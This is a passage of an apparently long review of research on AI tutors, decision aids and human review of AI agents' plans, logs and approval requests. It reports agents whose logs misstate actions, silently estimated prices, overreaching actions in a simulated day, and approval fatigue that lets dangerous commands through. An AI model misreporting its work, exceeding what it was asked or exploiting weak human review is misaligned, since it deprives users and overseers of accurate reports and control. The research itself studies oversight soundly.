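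This is weak evidence against Socratic tutoring, because the Maryland tool did not always withhold answers. Instructors could choose between a tutoring mode and one that taught directly. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7% asked for feedback on their own work. Some of the drop in participation may be harmless, for instance if students asked the AI about a deadline instead of looking it up, but that wouldn't explain the lower grades. The estimates are also less certain because the researchers randomised 30 instructors rather than individual students.

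### Tutors that step in after a mistake

Other trials tested tutors that didn't wait for students to ask. Asher and colleagues taught 400 American adults to write equations for fences. Each person tried three practice problems and received one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt. The first group saw only the correct equation. The second also saw a standard explanation, and the third saw both plus an AI-written account of their own mistake. The fourth worked with a Socratic tutor whose prompt included the correct equation and the standard explanation.

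Everyone then took a test without help. It included harder versions of the practised problems, one type of problem the session had not covered, and one problem that combined several features.

| Feedback | Practised kinds | Untaught kind | Combined problem | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 min |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 min |
| Explanation of own mistake | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 min |
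| Socratic tutor | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 min |

On the kinds of problem they had practised, people who had the Socratic tutor scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two groups that received explanations, a difference that was barely statistically significant. They did no better on the other two problems. The researchers had predicted no benefit, which makes it less likely that they went looking for a favourable result. But the tutor took almost twice as long, enough time for the other groups to have tried about three more problems. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that this extra practice might have helped those groups just as much.

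The tutor led people to the right equation after 64% of their mistakes. People who corrected more of their mistakes also did better on the test, although the most able participants were probably the most likely to correct them.

The Socratic group found the session less frustrating and more interesting than the groups that received explanations, even though it took longer. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people found forcing designs more complex. Learners may tolerate questions more readily because they came to learn, and this tutor usually helped them succeed within a few minutes.

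In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a tutor of this kind on a much larger scale. Over 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee used NUMI, practice software the researchers had built. Half had an AI tutor that guided them through their mistakes, while the rest could see a worked solution. The researchers also required half of each group to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so that students could not advance just by getting one answer from the AI.

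The tutor made students slower but more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake. In a test a week later, students with both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule scored about three percentage points higher than students with the rule alone on the first kind of problem they had practised. The difference was only marginally significant, and there was none on the matching problem from a topic they had not practised. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* adds that the benefit was mainly on the easiest questions. Still, a gain measured after a week is better evidence of learning than one measured immediately, and this comparison used the same software with and without the tutor.

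*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of an AI tutor with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools, all using Eedi's maths platform. When students got a question wrong, they received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats, a human tutor wrote the messages. In others, Google's LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted messages in a Socratic style, and a human tutor approved or changed each one.

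Students who chatted with LearnLM got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a prewritten hint. The difference between LearnLM and the human tutors could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, but the advantage over hints is more convincing. Because a person checked every message, we can't tell from the trial how well LearnLM would have done alone.

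The supervisors' edits show that LearnLM would have struggled with pacing on its own. They approved about three-quarters of its 3,617 drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors. But 44.3% of their edits, affecting about one draft in nine, adjusted the pace so that students wouldn't lose patience. One tutor said LearnLM would ask students who had already found the answer to explore further why it was right, when they just wanted to move on.

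### Why some tutors helped more than others

The most obvious difference is who starts the conversation. Students had to start it with Khanmigo, and most of them didn't after most of their mistakes. In the three trials with more encouraging results, students got help after a mistake whether or not they had asked for it. This resembles a cognitive forcing function, except that the interruption follows the student's answer instead of the AI's. Opening Khanmigo's chat window by default didn't have the same effect, because students could carry on without replying. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to be more active during practice.

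However, more conversation doesn't guarantee more learning. In the Turkish trial, students sent far more messages to the hint-giving tutor than to the plain chatbot, but those who used the tutor did no better on the exam than students with books. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised that the tutor wouldn't give them answers, though the number of messages they sent it grew from session to session, which counts against that explanation.

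A more likely explanation is that the hints gave away too much of the solution. Students scored about 65% in practice with the tutor and about 32% on very similar problems without it. The tutor's prompt forbade giving the full solution but allowed a hint to include the next step beyond what the student had worked out, so a patient student could get the whole solution one step at a time. Pisan's levels of help are meant to prevent this by limiting how much each reply reveals.

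The successful tutors also made students produce a correct answer themselves. In the NUMI trial, the three-in-a-row rule required students to solve new problems after getting help. Eedi gave students the same question again after the chat, and the tutor in the fence experiment kept asking for the equation. Requiring another attempt might produce some of the benefit without any AI. The NUMI results suggest that it isn't the whole explanation, because the rule alone had no clear effect a week later.

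The quality of the material a tutor is given also matters. The tutor in the fence experiment had the correct equation before the conversation began, and LearnLM had a description of the misunderstanding behind each wrong answer. A general chatbot in study mode has to work these out from what the student types. This was a serious problem for GPT-4 in 2023. It should be less of one for current models, at least in school subjects, though a model that can solve a problem may still misjudge what a student has misunderstood.

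These explanations come from comparing trials that differ in age group, subject, length and what the comparison group received. A few hours of tutoring for adults who volunteered online may not predict what happens to a 12-year-old over two years. Even the better results are small and mostly concern material people had just practised.

### Questions for people who have to decide

Someone making a decision usually wants the answer, so withholding it has a drawback that it doesn't have for a student. In the earlier hypothetical example, people who saw the AI's recommendations were right 76% of the time, so questions alone would be an improvement only if they led people to be right more often than that.

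In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry and colleagues (2023) tested whether questions can improve judgment by having 204 people assess whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no help from the AI, some got an explanation of its verdict, and others got the same kind of information in the form of a question. Suppose the statement is that flu vaccines don't work because a vaccinated neighbour caught the flu. A reader given an explanation would be told that one case doesn't prove this, while a reader given a question would be asked whether it does and left to decide. People who got questions were better at recognising flawed statements than both other groups.

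In this experiment the AI was always right, so its questions always drew attention to something relevant. The result therefore can't show whether questions reduce overreliance. A question like the one about the vaccine also strongly hints at the answer, and similar questions from an AI that had misunderstood the argument could mislead people.

The later evidence is indirect and mixed. Building on people's own reasoning slightly improved decisions in the investment study by Reicherts and colleagues. But in the exercise study by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, where the AI was sometimes wrong, showing the explanation without the recommendation increased some people's overreliance on the AI.

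## Plan and process review in AI agents

An AI agent can edit files, run commands or buy a ticket, so a mistake may already have done harm by the time the user sees the result. Many agents therefore let the user check their work at several points. Magentic-UI, a research prototype that operates a web browser, shows a plan that the user can edit, asks for approval before doing anything irreversible, and records its steps with screenshots. Its researchers have also tried listing the assumptions the agent made.

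Each of these lets the user check something different. Suppose a family asks an agent how much they would save with annual aquarium passes.

| What the user sees | What they can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| A plan, before work starts | Whether the agent understood the request and chose a sensible approach | Whether it will carry out each step properly, or what it will do if a price is missing |
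| A request for approval, during the work | Whether they want this action, such as a payment | Effects the request doesn't describe, and anything the agent does without asking |
| A record of steps, afterwards | Whether the pages and sums support the answer | Pages the agent never opened |
| A list of assumptions | Whether the agent guessed right, for instance about where the family lives | Assumptions missing from the list |

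### Questions about the plan

A plan is much shorter than the work that follows from it, so it should be the easiest thing to check. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about a plan help people judge the result. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, OpenAI's GPT-4o had already written a plan and a draft. Three of the five plans had a flaw (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

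Participants read the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were to use. What came next depended on the group:

- The assumptions group picked a step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in it, choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- The what-if group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third group answered both kinds of question.
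- The control group just clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted overreliance when someone's feedback accepted flawed work.

The assumptions group overrelied least and judged the work most accurately, while the what-if group did worst on both measures. The differences between these two groups were significant, and the test statistics imply that they were at most about 20 percentage points in overreliance and 12 in accuracy. No other differences on these measures were significant, so the experiment shows that assumptions questions work better than what-if questions but not that they work better than no questions.

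The appendix makes the size of the effect harder to judge. It gives adjusted accuracy rates of 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the group given both kinds of question, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group, which is the reverse of the main result. The same analysis reports higher accuracy on flawed drafts than on sound ones, also the reverse of the main text. The analysis probably counted wrong judgments as right ones.

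People who answered both kinds of questions were no more accurate than the other groups, and they found the questions more mentally demanding than the assumptions group did. They also rated their questions as more helpful than either of the other groups rated theirs. According to the paper's abstract, users found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumptions questions, but the ratings for the two kinds did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both kinds, six preferred the assumptions questions and four the what-if questions.

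Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the assumptions questions worked better because a plan already contains its assumptions, whereas people have to imagine the effects of a change. GPT-4o also wrote the assumptions questions for each step, including suggested answers, while the what-if questions came from a template. A list of possible assumptions may work partly as a hint. One interviewee didn't know how to start checking a draft until an assumptions question prompted them to return to the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source material.

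Participants saw the draft before they answered, so the experiment tested how people use a plan to judge finished work. People may find it harder to see a plan's flaws when they have to approve it before the work is done.

### Reading the record afterwards

A good plan can still go wrong in execution. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

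In the first, people used the agent for set tasks, including the aquarium question. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that question gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the people affected noticed. The log can also be wrong. Someone ordering a pizza with side dishes read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

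Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the second study tested three ways to summarise a finished task. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second, a citation display, was a short written answer with links to screenshots. The third, a specification, was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the agent's assumptions. For each display, people judged two wrong answers and one right one.

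| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | All answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.1% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52.2% | 83.3% | 62.9% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65.2% | 100% | 77.1% | 525 s |

The specification did best but took more than two minutes longer. Each display had different tasks, and people judged wrong answers only about 23 times per display, so some of the gap may come from the tasks.

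When people accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a page in one of them. False confidence in the process may explain why the flowchart, which shows little else, did worst. As with the reasoning displays, people can find an account convincing without checking the part that matters.

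In the third study, the researchers added the checklist and assumptions to the full record, with links between them, and compared this version with the ordinary record. The agent now ran on a newer model, GPT-5. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | Record with checklist and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
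| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not reduce overreliance, since people accepted 46% of the wrong answers both with it and with the ordinary record. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary record. People caught wrong answers faster with the new interface, though with so few participants this could be chance. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which is worrying in a tool for finding mistakes.

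This is probably partly because of how the researchers filled in the checklist. They gave a requirement a green tick whenever the agent had recorded meeting it, even if it hadn't. Participants were therefore partly checking the agent's claims against its own account, and a row of green ticks looks reassuring. A separate system that tested each requirement might do better. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the two interfaces. Even so, some wondered whether the agent had missed better sources. One participant said they were trusting the agent to have searched thoroughly, because "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong".

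### Requests for approval

An approval request resembles a cognitive forcing function, since the agent stops until the user responds. But the user can respond with one click, and a long task may involve hundreds of requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of such requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Planting dangerous commands is a better test. The blog hyrax.dev, summarising Anthropic's data, reports that testers caught a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated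 system, so independent tests would be valuable.

Surveys also suggest that many developers don't read permission requests closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

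People who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without much scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Code review can't make up for this, because a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review requests less.

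Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Warning people about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make them review actions closely.

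Many approval requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

People may stop reading commands partly because they weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Suppose one command in 1,000 would destroy eight hours of work. Checking each command is then worth up to 29 seconds. Reading a clear description of its effects takes less time than that, but opening the script it runs and working out what it does usually takes longer.

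Giving people something concrete to inspect may help. Developers who looked at diffs, which show the changed lines in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, though these developers may simply be more careful. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most informative displays, such as diffs and plans, accompany the rarest kinds of approval, while everyday requests usually show only a command.

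### Asking less often

If people stop reading requests because there are too many, an obvious remedy is to send fewer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, and another had a model review the actions. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

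The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9 but gave the weakest protection. By calculation, about 60% of the overreaching actions went through, compared with about 40% when people judged every action and 46% with automated review. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent acted. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the reason for the extra approvals isn't clear. Fewer requests evidently didn't make people stricter about each one.

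In this experiment, people who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's test. They faced only 18 requests, which described everyday actions in plain language. Approval may work reasonably well when requests are few and easy to understand, but a coding agent's requests on a long task seldom are.

Products have reduced approval requests in other ways. An agent can work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, and ask only when it needs to go outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that this cut requests in Claude Code by 84%. Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, according to hyrax.dev, which infers that people read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex.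 That may be true, but users can also reject a plan to ask for changes, and a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

The remaining option is to replace the user's review with an automated one. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review that includes five commercial agents, found that often the only alternative to repeated permission requests was an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for many Claude Code subscribers. According to hyrax.dev, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had mostly missed, and it did not get worse as sessions went on.

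Automated review may well make the agent safer, but it doesn't strengthen the user's judgment. Plans, assumptions, records and approval requests appear in agents too, so designs that support judgment can be used there as well as in assistance products. But they work only where a person still reviews something, and many people use an agent to avoid that work. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every few seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

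## How much of the benefit comes from the interface and how much from the model

Products that support the user's judgment usually differ from their rivals in both interface and model, so comparing products can't show which of the two helped. To separate the effects, researchers need to test different interfaces with the same model and different models with the same interface. Doing both also shows whether a design that works with one model fails with another, which matters because companies often replace their models.

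### Same model, different interface

Several of the experiments already described kept the model the same:

| Experiment | What changed | Result | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | A forcing step before the advice | When the advice was wrong, right choices rose from 8% to 27%. Over all questions, they rose from 56% to 57%. | Little, though the AI was a simulation |
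| Puzzle pieces (Poelitz and colleagues) | A precise description instead of the AI's own message | People accepted 57% of wrong moves instead of 78% | The description gave information that the message often lacked |
| Turkish maths lessons (Bastani and colleagues) | Hints instead of answers | Exam scores were 32% instead of 27% | The tutor also had the right answers and teachers' notes |
| Entrance exam problems (Palod and colleagues) | A reasoning trace next to the answer | The gap between right and wrong answers accepted was 21 points instead of 8 | Chance, with 25 people per group |

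The meal experiment is the cleanest of these because everyone who saw the AI's advice saw the same advice. It shows that an interface alone can greatly change how people handle wrong advice, but that this may barely affect their overall accuracy.

In chatbots, the model writes much of what looks like interface. GPT-4 wrote the hints in the Turkish trial, R1 wrote the traces, and GPT-4o wrote the questions about assumptions in execution plans. A weaker model might have written worse hints and questions, which would have made the same designs look like failures.

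The same problem affects an experiment by Camuffo and colleagues, cited in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). People either examined the AI's suggestions critically or passively delegated to it, depending on whether they used a specially designed "copilot" or a general chatbot. But the two systems also worked differently internally, so the result can't be credited to the interface alone.

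### Same interface, different model

*First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode* describes how Furze tried the feature with two models soon after it came out in July 2025. He asked for help with a maths problem he had no idea how to solve. With o3, a reasoning model available to paying users, study mode gave a short reply that prompted him to recall related topics. With GPT-4o, the default model and the one available to free users, it worked through the problem and gave him the answer. That reply was much the same as the one he got with study mode off.

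This was one person trying one problem, and a chatbot can respond differently to the same question on another day. But it shows that instructions that make one model act as a tutor may have little effect on another. Here, students who couldn't pay would have got the version that gave away the answer.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, the company built study mode with instructions so that it could learn quickly from students' feedback, even though this led to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked best. That would probably make study mode more reliable, but it would also make the effects of the interface and the model harder to separate, since a new model could change how the tutor behaves while the screen looks the same.

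The Turkish trial gives stronger evidence that a design's benefit depends on the model. The hint-giving tutor's large lead during practice came mostly from problems that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. A model that could solve nearly all the problems would have removed most of that lead with no change to the interface.

The benefit doesn't always come from better advice. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters one of two AI assistants, one designed to give high-quality advice and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), reports that even the overconfident assistant improved people's forecasts. The experiment doesn't show why. Perhaps people benefited from discussing the question, which they could do with either assistant.

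### What happens as models improve

The accuracy formula shows how much a design can help as the AI's accuracy, *a*, rises. Suppose a design lowers the share of wrong advice that users accept by *d₋* and the share of right advice that they accept by *d₊*. If *h* is still the chance that users find the right answer after rejecting wrong advice, their accuracy changes by

ΔA = (1−a)·h·d₋ − a·d₊

The design breaks even when

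d₊ = h·d₋·(1−a)/a

The table shows what this means for a design that cuts overreliance by 20 percentage points when *h* is 0.5. The middle columns count answers per 1,000 questions.

| AI accuracy | Wrong AI answers | Extra questions users get right | Break-even drop in acceptance of right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 20 | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 1.1 points |
| 95% | 50 | 5 | 0.5 points |
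| 99% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 points |

Over 1,000 questions with an AI that is right 99% of the time, users reject two more of its ten wrong answers and get one of those questions right. Rejecting one more of its 990 right answers cancels that gain. The forcing designs in the meal experiment seem to have lowered the share of correct choices by about five percentage points when the advice was right, which is more than enough to cancel the gain in every row of the table.

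Showing by experiment that a design stays within these limits would also be hard. If people normally accept 90% of correct advice, each group would have to make about 29,000 judgments for a drop of half a percentage point to be twice its standard error. Most of the experiments described so far collected far fewer.

The table may even overstate the interface's benefit. A better model's remaining mistakes are probably harder to correct, so *h* should fall. If it fell to 0.1, the break-even drop at 99% accuracy would be only 0.02 points. People may also become less careful with a model that is seldom wrong, which leaves more overreliance to reduce. But even if they caught and corrected every mistake, their accuracy could rise by at most one point, and a 30-second wait before each of 1,000 answers would add more than eight hours.

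### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula weights all mistakes equally. If accepting a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even drop at 99% accuracy rises from 0.1 points to about 10, and many designs become worth using.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI advice on 100 cases modelled on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the AI system, the advice contained an error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Rejecting good advice can also be dangerous, since doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

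More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. Users can't catch an omission by rejecting bad advice, and a confidence label on each recommendation won't reveal a missing one. Asking doctors to write their own plan first might work better, because they could then notice if the AI left out something they had included.

Some mistakes are also easy for the user to catch. For example, the AI may assume that a patient still takes a drug she stopped last month. If the interface displays that assumption, she can correct it without becoming suspicious of everything else. In such cases *h* is close to 1 and *d₊* is close to 0, so the design is useful however accurate the model is.

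The formula doesn't fit questions of value, such as whether to leave your friends for a better job in another city, because there may be no right answer against which to measure the AI's accuracy. Companies face such questions too. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) notes, citing research on business forecasting, that reducing forecast errors doesn't necessarily produce the best business results. People may have to balance accuracy against broader aims.

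The formula also leaves out what people can do without the AI. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) reports a trial with 573 consultants on data science tasks outside their skills. Those who received ChatGPT and training in how to use it scored higher on three tasks than those who didn't. But there was no evidence that they were better afterwards at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. For people who will need the skill themselves, a design that lowers their accuracy today may still be worthwhile if they learn from it.

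### People with AI compared with AI alone

A good interface may improve people's decisions and still leave them less accurate than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

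People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the review shows this especially well, because the interface, the AI's accuracy and the pool of participants were the same in each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
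|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, a design's success depends on how the model's ability compares with the user's, and the same interface could help an expert and the AI do better together than either would alone, while making a beginner less accurate than the AI alone.

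Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference across these experiments. This suggests that the relative ability of the person and the AI matters more than these two interface features, which researchers have studied most. But the experiments differed in many other ways, which could hide a modest benefit, and poor explanations were counted together with good ones. People with AI did better on open-ended tasks such as writing than on choices between fixed options. The experiments also predate current models.

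A method that doesn't require anyone to evaluate the AI's advice makes the role of relative ability easier to see. In the procedure tested by Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, their decision stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose there are two options, each person is right with probability *p*, and everyone's mistakes are independent. The method's accuracy is then

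p·a + [p(1−a) + (1−p)a]·p

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers disagreements that the second person settles correctly. It follows that the method beats the AI alone only if

a < p² / (p² + (1−p)²)

For people who are right 70% of the time, this limit is about 84%. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the method reaches 82.6%, which is better than either alone. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, it reaches only 86.8%, which is worse than the AI alone. The method helps less if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, because they then agree on wrong answers.

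Berger and colleagues tested the method on six existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts. It was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. That is a good reason to add an AI to a group of people, but not necessarily to involve people when the AI is much better than they are.

#### Medicine

In April 2026, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 101 non-specialist American doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two using ordinary references, two with a chatbot running GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored below leading models working alone.

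When doctors did use the chatbot, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans, so overreliance doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of the chatbot's recommendations to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or the chatbot achieved. This suggests that the doctors and the chatbot caught different things.

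However, the calculation scored the chatbot on what it had told these doctors, often after only one or two messages, so it doesn't show that the combined plans would beat GPT-5.4 working from the full case with careful instructions. An interface that listed each recommendation and had the doctor accept or reject it might recover some of the lost benefit, while one that made the AI's advice harder to get would probably lose more of it.

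Another AI can also catch different mistakes. In the same research, models that reviewed the work of other companies' models did an average of 2.6 points better than models that reviewed their own. So a human reviewer has to add something that a second model would miss.

#### Forecasting

Csaszar and colleagues asked AI models and people, including 346 managers and three trained investors, to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter while the fundraising was still under way. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best human forecaster. Combining human and AI predictions did not beat the best model, as expected with such a large difference in ability. But the researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so people had no chance to question or correct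 the AI.

Professional forecasters are much closer to the best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference that could easily be chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also puts AI about level with top human forecasters, though it last collected their forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate.

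Combining people with AI should help most when they are about equally good and make different mistakes. Both conditions may now be true of professional forecasters and AI, but they may not stay true for long if AI keeps improving.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a small pilot study of live collaboration in which people forecast events on a betting site, either without AI or with one of four models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened. On the scale in the table, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 25.

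| Forecasters | Number of people | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |

The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI had less error than the best models alone (4.6). But all 42 people with AI averaged an error of about 13.6, calculated from the table, only slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models. Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, so the best group may have done well because of who was in it rather than how they worked. Its members scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to take another person's perspective.

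Ming found that people's own scores on reasoning tests did not predict their accuracy with AI, but did not report how accuracy varied with the model they used. So despite its title, the study doesn't show that the choice of model was unimportant.

In a further test, 30 people used a weak model that Ming had retrained to withhold answers and ask questions. Nine of them reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of the 42 in the main study, a difference that could easily be chance. People who would otherwise have copied an answer did about as well as people without AI. Satisfaction was 1 or 2 out of 10. Both the model and the way it responded had changed, so the test can't show which caused these results.

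### Training the user instead

Designers can also leave the interface unchanged and teach people to reason better. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,053 first-year students. According to OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), the students attended Bocconi University, whose researchers worked with the company on the experiment.

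Some classes had access to ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Others played a short game that taught causal reasoning, meaning how to set out a chain of causes, explain why each link works and say when it might fail. Some classes got both, and some got neither. Every student then had to advise the university's shop, in up to 180 words, on how to get more alumni to know about and use it.

The table shows the effect of each treatment on its own. SD stands for standard deviation.

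| Outcome | ChatGPT | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Graders' score, from 1 to 5 | +0.86 | Slightly negative |
| Clear chain of causes and effects | +0.45 SD | +0.15 SD |
| Explaining why an idea would work | No clear effect | +0.55 SD |
| Saying when an idea might fail | No clear effect | +0.85 SD |
| Variety of ideas within an answer | Small increase | About +0.5 SD |

ChatGPT raised the scores of students' answers, while training changed how they reasoned. Students who had both ChatGPT and training kept the main benefits of each. Their chains of cause and effect were also clearer, by about 0.48 SD more than the two separate effects would predict. After the researchers accounted for reasoning, ideas and writing style, the effect of ChatGPT on scores fell from 0.86 points to 0.36. This suggests that ChatGPT improved the content of the answers as well as their polish.

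Training may have failed to raise scores partly because of the grading. Graders gave lower scores to answers that explained why an idea would work or when it might fail, and to answers unlike other students'. The rubric was about awareness and use of the shop, so the lower scores don't mean the reasoning was bad. They also don't show that the more unusual ideas would have sold more merchandise.

OpenAI's summary says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT". The experiment can't establish this, because it didn't trace how students arrived at their answers. The researchers also told the trained students to use what they had learned, so we don't know how many would have done so unprompted. They randomised by class, with only 13 classes, and didn't test anyone again later without ChatGPT.

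Everyone in this experiment used the same interface, so it can't show whether training works better than redesigning the product. A chatbot that asked students why their idea would work and when it might fail might have had a similar effect. *AI Watchdog* compared the two approaches. A warning during the conversation made people less likely to follow a manipulative chatbot. Briefing them beforehand had no detectable benefit, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest one.

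## Whether such designs favour assistance products over autonomous agents

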